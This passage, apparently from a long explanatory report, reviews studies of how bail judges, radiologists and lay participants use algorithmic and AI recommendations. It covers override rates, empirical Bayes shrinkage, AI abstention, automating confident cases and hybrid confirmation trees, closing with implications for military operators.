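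Judges might also have aims that the law forbids, such as keeping a parent out of jail. Angelova and colleagues checked whether the results changed with the defendant's race, age, education or type of charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. But this check can't rule out aims tied to facts the researchers didn't examine. For example, a judge who knowingly released a risky defendant so that the defendant could look after a sick relative would look unskilled.

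Judges can also affect the outcome they are predicting. High-skill judges were 13 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment, while low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' "skill" lies in setting better release conditions rather than in deciding whom to release. Their decisions would still be better, but training judges to predict risk more accurately wouldn't reproduce that benefit.

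### A new recommendation for the same risk

When the city's recommendation changed from release to detain, the displayed score also rose from 5 to 6. The 14-point fall in releases therefore combines the effects of the worse score and the recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates these two effects in Kentucky.

Kentucky's algorithm gave defendants up to 24 points. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a past felony conviction added one. Defendants were rated low risk (0 to 5 points), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more). A court officer phoned the judge and could pass on the risk level, but the judge didn't hear the exact score. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation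 for high-risk defendants and didn't change how the algorithm calculated risk.

Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who got no money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Judges therefore still set money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. They could do so by giving the officer a short reason such as "flight risk".

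The most informative comparison is between people with 13 and 14 points, just either side of the cutoff. Before the law, people with 13 points were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because fewer of them had a felony conviction. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The recommendation caused the increase of about 6 percentage points, which is large given that only 16% of people with 14 points avoided money bail.

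The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some judges may have been using it for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, she concludes that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common for defendants near the cutoff.

Albright's explanation is that, after the law took effect, judges could blame the legislature's recommendation for a release that went wrong. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can tell whether a detained person would have behaved well. The blame for a bad release works like the penalty for failed overrides in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

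The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. It shows that judges responded to more than new information about the defendant's risk. But their thresholds may have moved for reasons other than fear of blame. Judges may have thought elected legislators had the right to decide how lenient bail should be, or they may have followed the recommendation to avoid having to give a reason.

In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) reports that judges with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the new recommendation. As a result, although the recommendation was the same for everyone with a given score, it widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same score. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political cover. Those places probably differ in other ways, such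 as crime and local politics, and Kentucky didn't randomly assign judges to them, so the reason remains uncertain.

### Before an election

A judge can also treat the same recommendation differently from one month to the next. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges up for re-election in competitive partisan races became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

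These judges probably needed less persuading to detain because releasing someone who then commits a crime hurts a judge more during a campaign. It is unlikely that they briefly came to believe the algorithm was more accurate. A supervisor who measured a judge's override rate in October and again in December could get quite different results, even though neither the judge's skill nor the algorithm had changed.

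Angelova and colleagues found little change in misconduct around elections and conclude that this kind of public scrutiny doesn't make judges use algorithms more effectively. They may be right, but a small change in misconduct is weak evidence for that conclusion. Suppose judges in the mid-Atlantic city had released 44% of high-risk defendants instead of 54%. High-risk defendants were about 16% of the total, so even if the extra people detained had a misconduct rate of 29%, the overall rate among released defendants would have fallen by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A better test would be whether the extra people judges detained before elections were riskier than the high-risk defendants they still released.

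## Radiologists shown the same AI probabilities

The bail judges saw a score for each defendant's risk, which is a poor measure of how confident the system was in its recommendation. Radiologists in a large experiment saw something much closer to a confidence score. For each chest X-ray, an AI gave the probability that each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a broken rib, was present. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed the results of 140 radiologists to find out who became more or less accurate with these probabilities.

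### Reading with and without the AI

The X-rays came from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals, and the probabilities came from CheXpert, a neural network for chest X-rays. Before the experiment, radiologists read about the AI's performance in earlier tests and looked at 50 example X-rays with its output, according to *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), an economic analysis of the same experiment. During the experiment, they gave their own probability for each finding, on a scale from 0 to 100.

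Yu and colleagues combined two designs. In the first, 107 radiologists from companies that read scans remotely each judged 60 X-rays, 30 with the AI's probabilities and 30 without. Nobody saw the same X-ray twice, so a radiologist could seem to benefit from the AI just because the 30 assisted cases happened to be easier.

The second design avoids that problem. Thirty-three radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 X-rays four times: with neither the AI nor the patient's clinical history, with each alone, and with both. Sessions were at least two weeks apart so that the radiologists would forget what they had seen. This seems to have worked, because Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists moved towards the AI's probability when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it in an earlier session.

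The researchers' reference for accuracy was the average of the probabilities given by five experienced chest radiologists in New York. A radiologist's absolute error is the distance from that reference, and the AI's effect is the reduction in that error. If the reference is 95 and a radiologist says 70 without the AI and 85 with it, the error falls from 25 to 10, so the effect is +15. A negative effect means the radiologist did worse with the AI. The reference is only an expert consensus, so a radiologist who correctly spotted something the five experts missed would count as wrong.

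Over all 15 findings, individual effects ranged from −1.295 to +1.440. These effects are small on a 100-point scale, but so were radiologists' errors without the AI, which ranged from about 6 to 14 points when averaged across findings. Most findings are absent from most X-rays and easy to rule out. On whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from −8.914 to +5.563.

Radiologists generally caught more findings with the AI but differed in whether they also raised more false alarms. Averaged over the findings, sensitivity (the share of real findings that a radiologist caught) rose by an estimated 1.9 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the radiologist. The change in specificity (the share of absent findings correctly ruled out) ranged from a fall of 4.0 points to a rise of 3.1.

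### Shrinking noisy results

Some radiologists would have appeared to gain more than others by chance, even if the AI had affected everyone equally. To allow for this, Yu and colleagues used empirical Bayes shrinkage, which pulls each radiologist's result towards the group average, and pulls noisier results more strongly.

The first step is to subtract the variance expected from chance, as in the earlier example of override rates. Suppose the observed effects average +0.1 and the subtraction leaves a real variance of 0.36. The second step applies this formula to each radiologist:

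shrunk effect = group average + w × (observed effect − group average)

w = real variance / (real variance + the radiologist's squared standard error)

Here are three invented radiologists with the same observed effect but different amounts of noise:

| Radiologist | Observed effect | Standard error | w | Shrunk effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +2.1 | 0.4 | 0.69 | +1.5 |
| B | +2.1 | 0.8 | 0.36 | +0.8 |
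| C | +2.1 | 1.2 | 0.20 | +0.5 |

All three seem to have gained about two points, but C's result is so noisy that the best guess for C's gain is close to the group average. The ranges Yu and colleagues report were probably calculated after shrinkage, since their methods section includes individual effects among the values they shrank. The raw ranges would be wider.

The researchers then split 136 radiologists at the median effect. After shrinkage, the upper half had gained an average of 0.472 points and the lower half had lost 0.357. The difference of about 0.83 points is a benchmark for what a perfect predictor could achieve. A hospital can't use this split to pick out the radiologists who will benefit, because making it requires already knowing who benefited.

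Sorting people by a result and then comparing the two halves on that same result will always produce a gap. If 136 people each rolled a die ten times, the half with the highest totals would have a much higher average than the other half, and the difference would be highly significant on a standard test. The tiny p-value that Yu and colleagues report for their split is therefore no evidence that radiologists really differed. The size of the gap is better evidence, because shrinkage would have pulled everyone to the same value if chance explained all the variation, but this depends on estimating the noise correctly. A firmer check would be to test, as was done with the bail judges, whether people's results on half their cases predict their results on the other half.

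### Experience was a poor guide

Yu and colleagues tested whether years of experience, specialising in chest radiology, and previous use of AI tools could predict who would benefit from the AI nearly as well as the benchmark. They fitted a model to half the radiologists, used it to predict who in the other half would benefit, and then swapped the halves. The radiologists predicted to gain less actually gained more on average (0.091 points) than those predicted to gain more (0.070 points). None of the three characteristics predicted who would benefit on its own either.

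Experience may still matter. If the two groups' margins of error are independent, the true difference could be as large as 0.4 points in the predicted direction, or about half the benchmark. The model also included only whether a radiologist had more than six years of experience, so it treated seven years the same as thirty. Still, a hospital that offered the AI only to its junior staff, or only to those who had used similar tools, would have no good reason to expect better results.

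Two reviews from other areas of medicine broadly agree. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which pools studies of three-dimensional breast imaging, found no significant improvement with AI for junior radiologists, senior radiologists or both together. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that seniority did not significantly explain why AI-assisted performance varied between studies until the analysis also accounted for the type of scan. Junior doctors with AI then performed worse than senior doctors with AI. This compares final performance, so it doesn't show which group gained more from the AI. Both reviews compare groups of doctors, and individuals within those groups could have differed as widely as Yu and colleagues' radiologists.

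### A false link between skill and benefit

Yu and colleagues tested whether weaker radiologists, who have more mistakes to correct, gain the most from AI. They used each radiologist's error without the AI as a measure of skill. But that error is also used to calculate the benefit, so using the same cases for both creates a correlation between skill and benefit even where there is no real relationship.

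Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled and the AI helps neither of them. Both have an average error of 10 in the long run. On the first 15 X-rays they read without the AI, A is unlucky and B is lucky. On the next 15, their luck evens out:

| Radiologist | Error without AI, first 15 | Error without AI, next 15 | Error with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 10 |

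An analyst who uses only the first 15 X-rays will conclude that A is less skilled and gained 2 points from the AI, while B is more skilled and lost 2. The weaker radiologist seems to benefit more only because A's bad luck has ended, which is an example of reversion to the mean.

Split sampling removes the false link by measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. If the analyst measures skill on the first 15 X-rays and benefit on the next 15, A still looks weaker than B, but neither gains anything. To avoid wasting data, Yu and colleagues left out each X-ray in turn, measuring a radiologist's skill on all the other unassisted cases and the benefit on the one left out. In the first design, where nobody read the same X-ray both with and without assistance, they compared the error on the case left out with the radiologist's average error on the assisted cases.

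When the researchers deliberately used the naive method, measuring unassisted error and the benefit of assistance on the same cases, each extra point of error appeared to bring 0.357 points of extra benefit, a highly significant result. With split sampling, the slope was still positive but no longer significant. The average effects showed no steady trend across groups ordered from lowest to highest unassisted error: −0.25, −0.21, +0.59, +0.30 and −0.42.

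A modest link between skill and benefit may remain, though. The slope was 0.309 before correction for noise in measured skill and 0.357 after, which implies that about 13% of the variation in measured skill was noise. By Yu and colleagues' formula, that much noise would have produced an uncorrected slope of only about 0.13 if skill had no real link with benefit. Unless they underestimated the noise, weaker radiologists probably did gain somewhat more, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

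Skill was a much better predictor of accuracy with the AI. The group of radiologists with the lowest unassisted error averaged about 8 points of error with the AI, and the group with the highest averaged about 15. A hospital that wants the most accurate readings should therefore choose its best radiologists, even if it can't tell which of them the AI will help.

### Knowing how good you are

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists, including 35 in a third design who read each X-ray first without the AI and then with it. He counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the experts' average. By this measure, accuracy rose from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it.

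Martin also separated the cases used to measure skill from those used to measure benefit. Radiologists whose unassisted accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.34 percentage points less from the AI, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). He then added a measure of calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. With both measures in the model, accuracy one standard deviation higher was significantly associated with 0.69 points less benefit, and calibration one standard deviation better was significantly associated with 0.49 points more.

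Agarwal and colleagues cite this as evidence that better-calibrated radiologists gain more, but that is true only among radiologists of similar accuracy. On its own, calibration did not predict the gain. Martin's coefficients imply that accuracy and calibration had a correlation of about 0.7, so radiologists who knew how accurate they were also tended to be more accurate. Better calibration was associated with a larger gain and higher accuracy with a smaller one, and the two roughly cancelled out. Radiologists who make many mistakes and know it should gain the most, but they are rare.

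The finding is also fairly fragile. Martin did not register the analysis in advance, and he co-wrote the earlier study whose theory he was testing. Two other measures of how well radiologists' confidence matched their accuracy gave results in the same direction, but neither was significant. In a subset of 140 radiologists, probably close to the group that Yu and colleagues studied, neither accuracy nor calibration was significant, though both results were again in the same direction. So the two analyses don't really conflict, but they can't independently confirm each other because they use the same experiment.

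Because there is no reliable predictor, Yu and colleagues suggest testing radiologists directly, with and without the AI, on cases like those they will see at work, but this would take many readings. In Martin's data, the benefit per case had a standard deviation of about 9.4 percentage points. If one radiologist read 60 X-rays both ways, the standard error of their average benefit would be about 1.2 points, more than twice the group's average gain. Reducing it to half a point would take roughly 350 X-rays, each read twice.

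### Confident and uncertain predictions

The AI's accuracy mattered more than any characteristic of the radiologist. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' errors fell by an average of 0.68 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their errors rose by 16.8 points, but only 371 of the roughly 215,000 assessments involved an AI error that large. Some of the apparent differences between radiologists may therefore come from which AI mistakes they happened to see.

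The direction of the AI's mistakes also mattered. Probabilities that were 20 to 40 points too high increased radiologists' errors by 2.9 points, while those that were too low by the same amount reduced them by 2.7 points. An AI mistake can help if the radiologist would have erred in the other direction. If the reference is 40 and the AI gives 15, a radiologist who would otherwise have said 70 might come down to 50. But the AI's mistakes arose naturally, so the X-rays it got wrong may have been unusual in other ways, and Yu and colleagues warn against treating these figures as an explanation of how radiologists think.

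AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a smaller study with a similar warning, that a confident algorithm can make an error more persuasive. The study had only six readers, and 30% of the AI's advice was wrong, far more than in a real clinic. It shows that wrong advice can mislead readers, but not how often it would in practice.

Agarwal and colleagues examined how radiologists used an AI's probabilities when judging two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI ranked cases more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its probabilities gave estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate.

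The average combined gains in some cases with losses in others. Seeing the AI's probability for a finding helped radiologists when that probability was very low, and made them do worse when it was in the middle of the range. It also helped when they had been unsure, but made them do worse when they had already been confident that the finding was absent. A rational radiologist who understood the probabilities could have ignored the unhelpful ones, and so should not have done worse on average in any of these situations.

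To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own:

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × log of the AI's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds without AI

Both weights would be 1 for someone who multiplied the odds in the usual way. In the best-fitting model, radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

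Suppose a finding is present in 20% of patients, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI gives a probability of 50%, or even odds, so its evidence favours the finding by 4 to 1. A radiologist puts the probability at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, from the same X-ray. Applying the estimated weights reduces the AI's evidence to about 1.4 to 1 and changes the radiologist's own odds to about 1 to 7. Combining the two gives the radiologist a new probability of about 17%.

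Compromising between the two estimates can be a mistake. Suppose the AI was reacting to a faint shadow that the radiologist had already seen and dismissed. The AI's probability then adds nothing, and the radiologist should have stayed at 10%. If this radiologist orders a follow-up whenever the probability is above 15%, the compromise leads to an unnecessary one. Giving the AI too little weight limits the damage from counting the same evidence twice, but it also makes the radiologist underuse any new information the AI provides.

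Operators are often told to pay more attention to a system's confidence. These radiologists also needed to know whether the system had detected anything they hadn't. A probability of 50% is quite strong evidence for an uncommon finding, even though it looks inconclusive.

The weights also varied between radiologists, with individual estimates centred close to the pooled figures. Two radiologists who start at 10% and see the same 50% from the AI could therefore reach different final probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues had 100 or 240 pairs of assessments with and without the AI from each radiologist in this analysis, far more than the West Point study had for each cadet. The finding that 48% of radiologists improved with the AI is less convincing evidence of individual differences, because about half would appear to improve even if the AI had no effect on anyone.

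Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported a similar call for separate roles from the physician Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, who also worked on the Agarwal paper.

### Benefit and override

These results don't measure how often a radiologist overrides the AI. The AI in the experiment gave probabilities without recommending a diagnosis, so there was no system threshold and nothing to accept or override. Changes in accuracy don't determine override rates either. Suppose two equally skilled radiologists each disagree with an AI on 20 cases, and the AI is right in 10 and the radiologist in the other 10. If one radiologist always overrides the AI and the other never does, both get 10 of the 20 right and so benefit equally from the AI.

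The best evidence on overrides comes from hospitals. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the AI on 84% of the scans where it reported a clot and 97% of those where it didn't. Some rejected half of the clots it reported, while others accepted nearly all of them. Female radiologists were 6 percentage points less likely than male radiologists to override the AI.

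Chance probably explains only part of that spread. The radiologists averaged roughly 250 scans each. If the AI reported a clot in one scan in ten, a typical radiologist would have seen about 25 reported clots. With an average rejection rate of 16%, chance alone would seldom produce a rate above about 30% for that many cases. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why a radiologist with 25 cases rejected half of them, though it could if the radiologist had seen only four or five.

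Timing could explain more of the difference between radiologists. They rejected 30% of reported clots at first but 12% by the second year. Someone who worked mostly in the early months would therefore look more sceptical than a colleague who joined later, even if both would have treated the same scan the same way at the same time. The rejection rate may have fallen because individuals came to trust the AI, or because the software or the mix of people reading the scans changed.

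It is also unclear whether accepting more of the AI's reports improved diagnoses. Patient mortality didn't change, but it is too imprecise a measure to show whether the radiologists who rejected half the reported clots were catching false alarms or missing real clots. As with the bail judges, we would need to know how the overrides turned out, which here means checking the disputed scans against a reliable diagnosis.

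## Fitting the threshold or the advice to the user

Experience didn't predict which radiologists would gain from the AI, but a hospital or a headquarters could still try to use other differences between people. It could keep one system threshold for everyone, set one for each group of operators, or learn one for each person. It could let operators adjust the display. It could also remove the choice between accepting and overriding by automating some decisions or by combining human and machine judgements with a fixed rule.

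Changing the system threshold can directly help only operators who accept too much advice. Suppose two operators have no evidence of their own and, given the harm from accepting wrong advice and from rejecting correct advice, both should accept advice when the system's confidence is at least 70%. Operator A accepts from 50%, so withholding advice below 70% stops A from following weak advice. Operator B accepts only from 90% and rejects good advice between 70% and 90%. No system threshold can correct that, because withholding advice doesn't make B accept more of it.

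Withholding some advice could still help B indirectly, if B became more willing to accept the rest.

### Silence for people who rate themselves as experts

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this on 455 people recruited online. Each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Every decision had four or five options, two good and the rest clearly worse. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then switch. They got no feedback on whether their choices were right.

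In one group, 213 people got advice every time. The researchers told the other 242 that the AI would advise only when its input was judged to be beneficial. On two tasks chosen at random from tasks three to six, regardless of the AI's confidence, these people saw the message "No advice available." On the last two tasks, everyone got advice, which always recommended a good option that the participant hadn't picked. The researchers counted how often people switched to it.

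The "experts" were the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest on three survey questions. They had no professional standing. Wolczynski and colleagues call this group the top 30%, although it made up only 25% of the sample.

| Acceptance on the last two tasks | Advice every time | Advice withheld twice | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
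| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

Weighted by group size, the two changes cancel almost exactly. A reader who saw only the average would have concluded that silence makes no difference.

The researchers registered their main prediction in advance, and the difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.016 with controls). This is decent evidence that experts and non-experts respond differently to silence. The evidence about how each group responds is weaker. The fall among non-experts could easily be chance, and the experts' rise, based on the published coefficients, is roughly 1.8 standard errors from zero without controls and 2.1 with them.

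Among experts, silence seems to have prevented a decline in accepting advice when their first answer was wrong. Acceptance rates were similar at first, at 61% in the group that would later encounter silences and 57% in the group that would not. They later rose to 67% with silences and fell to 41% without, though even that fall narrowly missed statistical significance.

Advice may seem more valuable when it is scarce, in which case silence should have raised experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations. It raised their confidence by only 2.8 points more than other people's on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error from about −5 to +11. This estimate is too imprecise to support the explanation or rule it out.

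Wolczynski and colleagues favour a different explanation, cognitive burden. A confident person has to weigh each recommendation against their own view, which is tiring, and silence from the AI gives them a rest. Experts who sometimes got no advice rated the task's mental burden at 2.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.64 for experts who always got advice. Non-experts averaged 2.81 either way.

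Burden explains only a small part of the effect, though. The researchers attribute 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance to it, compared with a total rise of 15 points among experts. They also report that silence had almost no effect on acceptance apart from its effect on burden. But their model assumed this remaining effect was the same for experts and non-experts, whose acceptance moved in opposite directions, so a rise in one group could have cancelled a fall in the other. Participants also rated the burden after finishing, and the task may have felt easier to people who had accepted more advice.

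The experts may instead have been reacting to the advice the comparison group received. On two tasks where the other group got no recommendation, the system recommended the alternative good option to people in the comparison group, even if they had already chosen well. Experts could reasonably lose patience with a system that recommends something else when their answer is already good. The researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but that comparison probably included only 50 or 60 people. A system that confirmed good answers instead might not have put the experts off.

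The AI's advice was also always sound, so accepting more of it could not do harm. If the system were sometimes wrong, silence might also make experts more willing to follow its wrong advice.

### What a tailored cutoff is worth

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* which decisions people should make at all. They revised the paper in August 2026, but the experiments date from 2024. In the first experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned more if they were accurate.

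Here is how the participants' estimated accuracy compares with what they would have achieved by simply agreeing with the AI:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from agreeing with the AI | Accuracy of people shown this probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People made their answers worse by departing from the AI when it was fairly sure, but their own research helped when it was unsure. People and the AI are equally accurate at AI probabilities of about 33% and 69%. The best policy is therefore to let the AI decide cases outside that range and to give people the cases inside it, showing them the AI's probability.

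People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a probability of 50%. This can be sensible, but it means people check least carefully when the AI is confidently wrong. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lost effort only modestly reduced the quality of people's own evidence.

Overconfidence did more damage. In the researchers' model, people gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6, when both should be about 1. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI's evidence favours "true" by 4 to 1, and a person's own evidence favours "false" by 2 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 2 to 1 for "true", but a person who uses the weights in the model ends up undecided.

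The radiologists in the previous section also under-responded to AI, but they did so because they gave its evidence far too little weight, not because they overrated their own. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. If so, training that corrected under-response in one group would do little for the other.

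In a second experiment, 2,000 new participants worked under five policies, each judging 40 statements:

| Policy | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% |
| System decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the AI | 74.7% |
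| System decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Dividing the cases between people and the AI therefore worked better than leaving them all to either one, but showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added almost nothing to the score.

The best policy uses the same cutoffs for everyone. To find out how much accuracy this loses, the researchers split participants from the first experiment into halves in four ways: by their understanding of the instructions, and by their accuracy, effort and overconfidence on the first 15 statements. They worked out separate cutoffs for each half. They predicted that the common policy would give 76.5% accuracy for the better performers and 74.0% for the worse ones. Tailoring the cutoffs raised both predictions by only 0.3 points. The largest gain for any group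 under any of the policies was half a point.

Tailoring adds so little because the person and the system are equally accurate at the cutoff. Moving it slightly changes who decides only in cases where their accuracy is similar. Suppose a skilled person's upper cutoff should be 75% instead of 69%, that 8% of cases fall between the two, and that this person is on average 2 percentage points more accurate than the system on those cases. Tailoring would then improve overall accuracy by 0.08 × 2, or 0.16 percentage points.

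This result is for halves of a population, so it could miss a few unusual people who would gain much more from a tailored policy. The researchers also predicted the gains without testing the tailored policies on anyone. But the common policy already removes the cases where the AI is confident from everyone's workload, including that of habitual overriders, who would probably do the most harm in those cases.

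People have less to add when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The share of statements that the best policy gives to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%. Sol alone scored 86.4%, the best policy would score 86.7%, and people who decided everything after seeing Sol's probability would score 83.0%. These figures assume that people would respond to Sol's stated probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. They also count both kinds of error equally, which a weapons operator could not do.

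### Learning one person's pattern

Finer tailoring means learning about each operator separately. Wolczynski and colleagues cite two attempts. Noti and Chen (2023) developed a system that learns when advice would benefit a decision-maker and offers it only then. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2025) used each person's strengths to decide when to withhold advice, which made the advice more likely to improve on that person's first judgement.

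The number of decisions needed to fit the threshold or the advice to an operator depends on what the system has to learn. Learning what the operator does takes fairly little data. About 100 recommendations at a given confidence level are enough to estimate an acceptance rate to within ten percentage points, and nobody has to know whether the recommendations were right.

Learning what helps an operator takes longer, because the correct answer must be known for decisions made both with and without advice. If advice raises someone's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it takes about 150 decisions of each kind for the gain to reach twice its standard error. If it raises accuracy only to 75%, it takes about 640 of each kind. Separate estimates for low, medium and high confidence would triple these totals. The system would also have to withhold advice at random, which a commander might accept in a simulator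 but not in live cases.

A compromise is to start each operator at the group average and move them toward their own record as evidence builds up, using the same shrinkage formula that Yu and colleagues applied to radiologists. In the earlier example, with 20 recommendations per operator, an operator's own record gets a weight of 0.61, which is the real variance divided by the observed variance. For someone who overrode 45% of recommendations in a unit that averaged 25%, the estimate would be about 37%. After 200 recommendations, the weight would rise to about 0.94.

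This keeps one unusual week from determining a newcomer's settings. But it estimates only how often the person overrides the recommendation, and the bail judges showed that people with similar override rates can make decisions of very different quality.

### Letting operators adjust the display

Operators could choose their own settings, so the system would not have to learn them. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, tested this with the amount of explanation an AI gave for its recommendations. Experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI explained more, but they engaged with it only grudgingly. When they could choose the level of explanation, they were more accurate whichever level they chose, and they disliked the AI less.

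That is a good argument for giving professionals a choice, but weak evidence for fitting explanations to people. If accuracy improves at every level people choose, the benefit seems to come from having the choice, and a poorly matched level might have worked just as well. Hood also found that people who received fuller explanations said they relied more on the AI, although their decisions showed no increase in reliance. Operators could therefore give misleading answers when asked which display makes them rely on a system properly.

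In the fact-checking experiment, people did as well with three rounded probabilities as with exact ones, so an operator who prefers a coarser scale could probably use one without doing much worse. Participants saw every probability as a number, so the experiment doesn't establish that labels such as "high" and "low" would work equally well.

Designers could also be tempted to exaggerate the scores for operators who under-respond. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of a display that shows 100% whenever the true probability is at least 75%, with similar exaggeration at the low end. Accuracy would be 74.7% if people took the scores at face value, but would fall to 73.3% once they learned what the scores meant, slightly below the 73.5% achieved with unexaggerated scores in the first experiment. Exaggerating by different amounts for different operators would probably fail even sooner,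 because two colleagues comparing screens would see different scores for the same track.

### Combining judgements without giving advice

Berger and colleagues propose removing the decision to accept or override. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's advice, breaks the tie.

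Let h be each person's accuracy and a the AI's. If all three make mistakes independently, the final answer is right with probability:

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the total is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%. Suppose the AI instead advises one person, who adopts right and wrong opposing advice at the rates given earlier for Berger and colleagues' pooled data. That person would be right about 75% of the time, less often than the AI alone.

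Real gains are smaller because people and AI tend to find the same cases hard. Across the ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than people with AI advice by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 overall. It was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. If those two differences stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage once the AI's accuracy fell from 77% to about 53%. An enemy who had learned to fool the AI might cause such a drop.

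The tree makes individual thresholds irrelevant, but individual skill still matters. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI advice, the tree improved on advice by 8 points for the least accurate third, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the most accurate third. These averages include tiebreakers of every skill level. With a tiebreaker from the least accurate third, all three groups did slightly worse than with advice. With a highly accurate tiebreaker, they did better than with advice by 17, 9.7 and 5.6 points respectively. A supervisor would therefore do better to test each person's skill at the task than to estimate how each responds to advice.

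The tree needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and a small crew on night watch may not have one available. The results also come from recombining old decisions. The people who made them didn't know that anyone would check their answers, and might have tried less hard if they had known.

Agarwal and colleagues found little to gain from combining judgements in their task. An ideal formula using both the AI's probability and the person's would have scored 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for their best policy. But the people in that calculation had already seen the AI's probability, so their judgements were not independent, and no second person was involved. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with advice, not with automating the confident cases. Both studies indicate that letting one person accept or override every recommendation wastes much of the information in the AI's predictions,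 but they don't show which alternative is better.

### Individual fit or fixed limits

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that confident, experienced users should get a system that sometimes withholds advice, while people who depend on guidance should get one that always advises. They would sort users with a short questionnaire when they join. Hood similarly wants managers to measure individual differences and balance them across teams.

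The opposing position is that training cannot reliably calibrate a person, so safety shouldn't depend on matching operators to systems. On this view, a system should recommend less, or nothing, wherever nobody has validated its scores, whoever the operator is.

The fact-checkers' results offer some support for the claim about training. The researchers told them that the AI was calibrated, checked that they had understood, gave them five practice statements and showed them the right answer after every statement. They still under-responded, and practice made little difference to their accuracy. But the median session lasted 44 minutes, so the study barely tests what months of military training could do.

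The argument about validated conditions is stronger. Suppose outputs marked 90% are right 90% of the time in testing, and operators shown that score are right 85% of the time. Letting the system decide is then better. But if the enemy introduces a new decoy that reduces the accuracy of those outputs to 60%, both the system and an operator whose settings encourage acceptance at 90% will be right only 60% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues point out that designers can recalibrate a system when conditions shift slowly, but an enemy has good reason to change them quickly.

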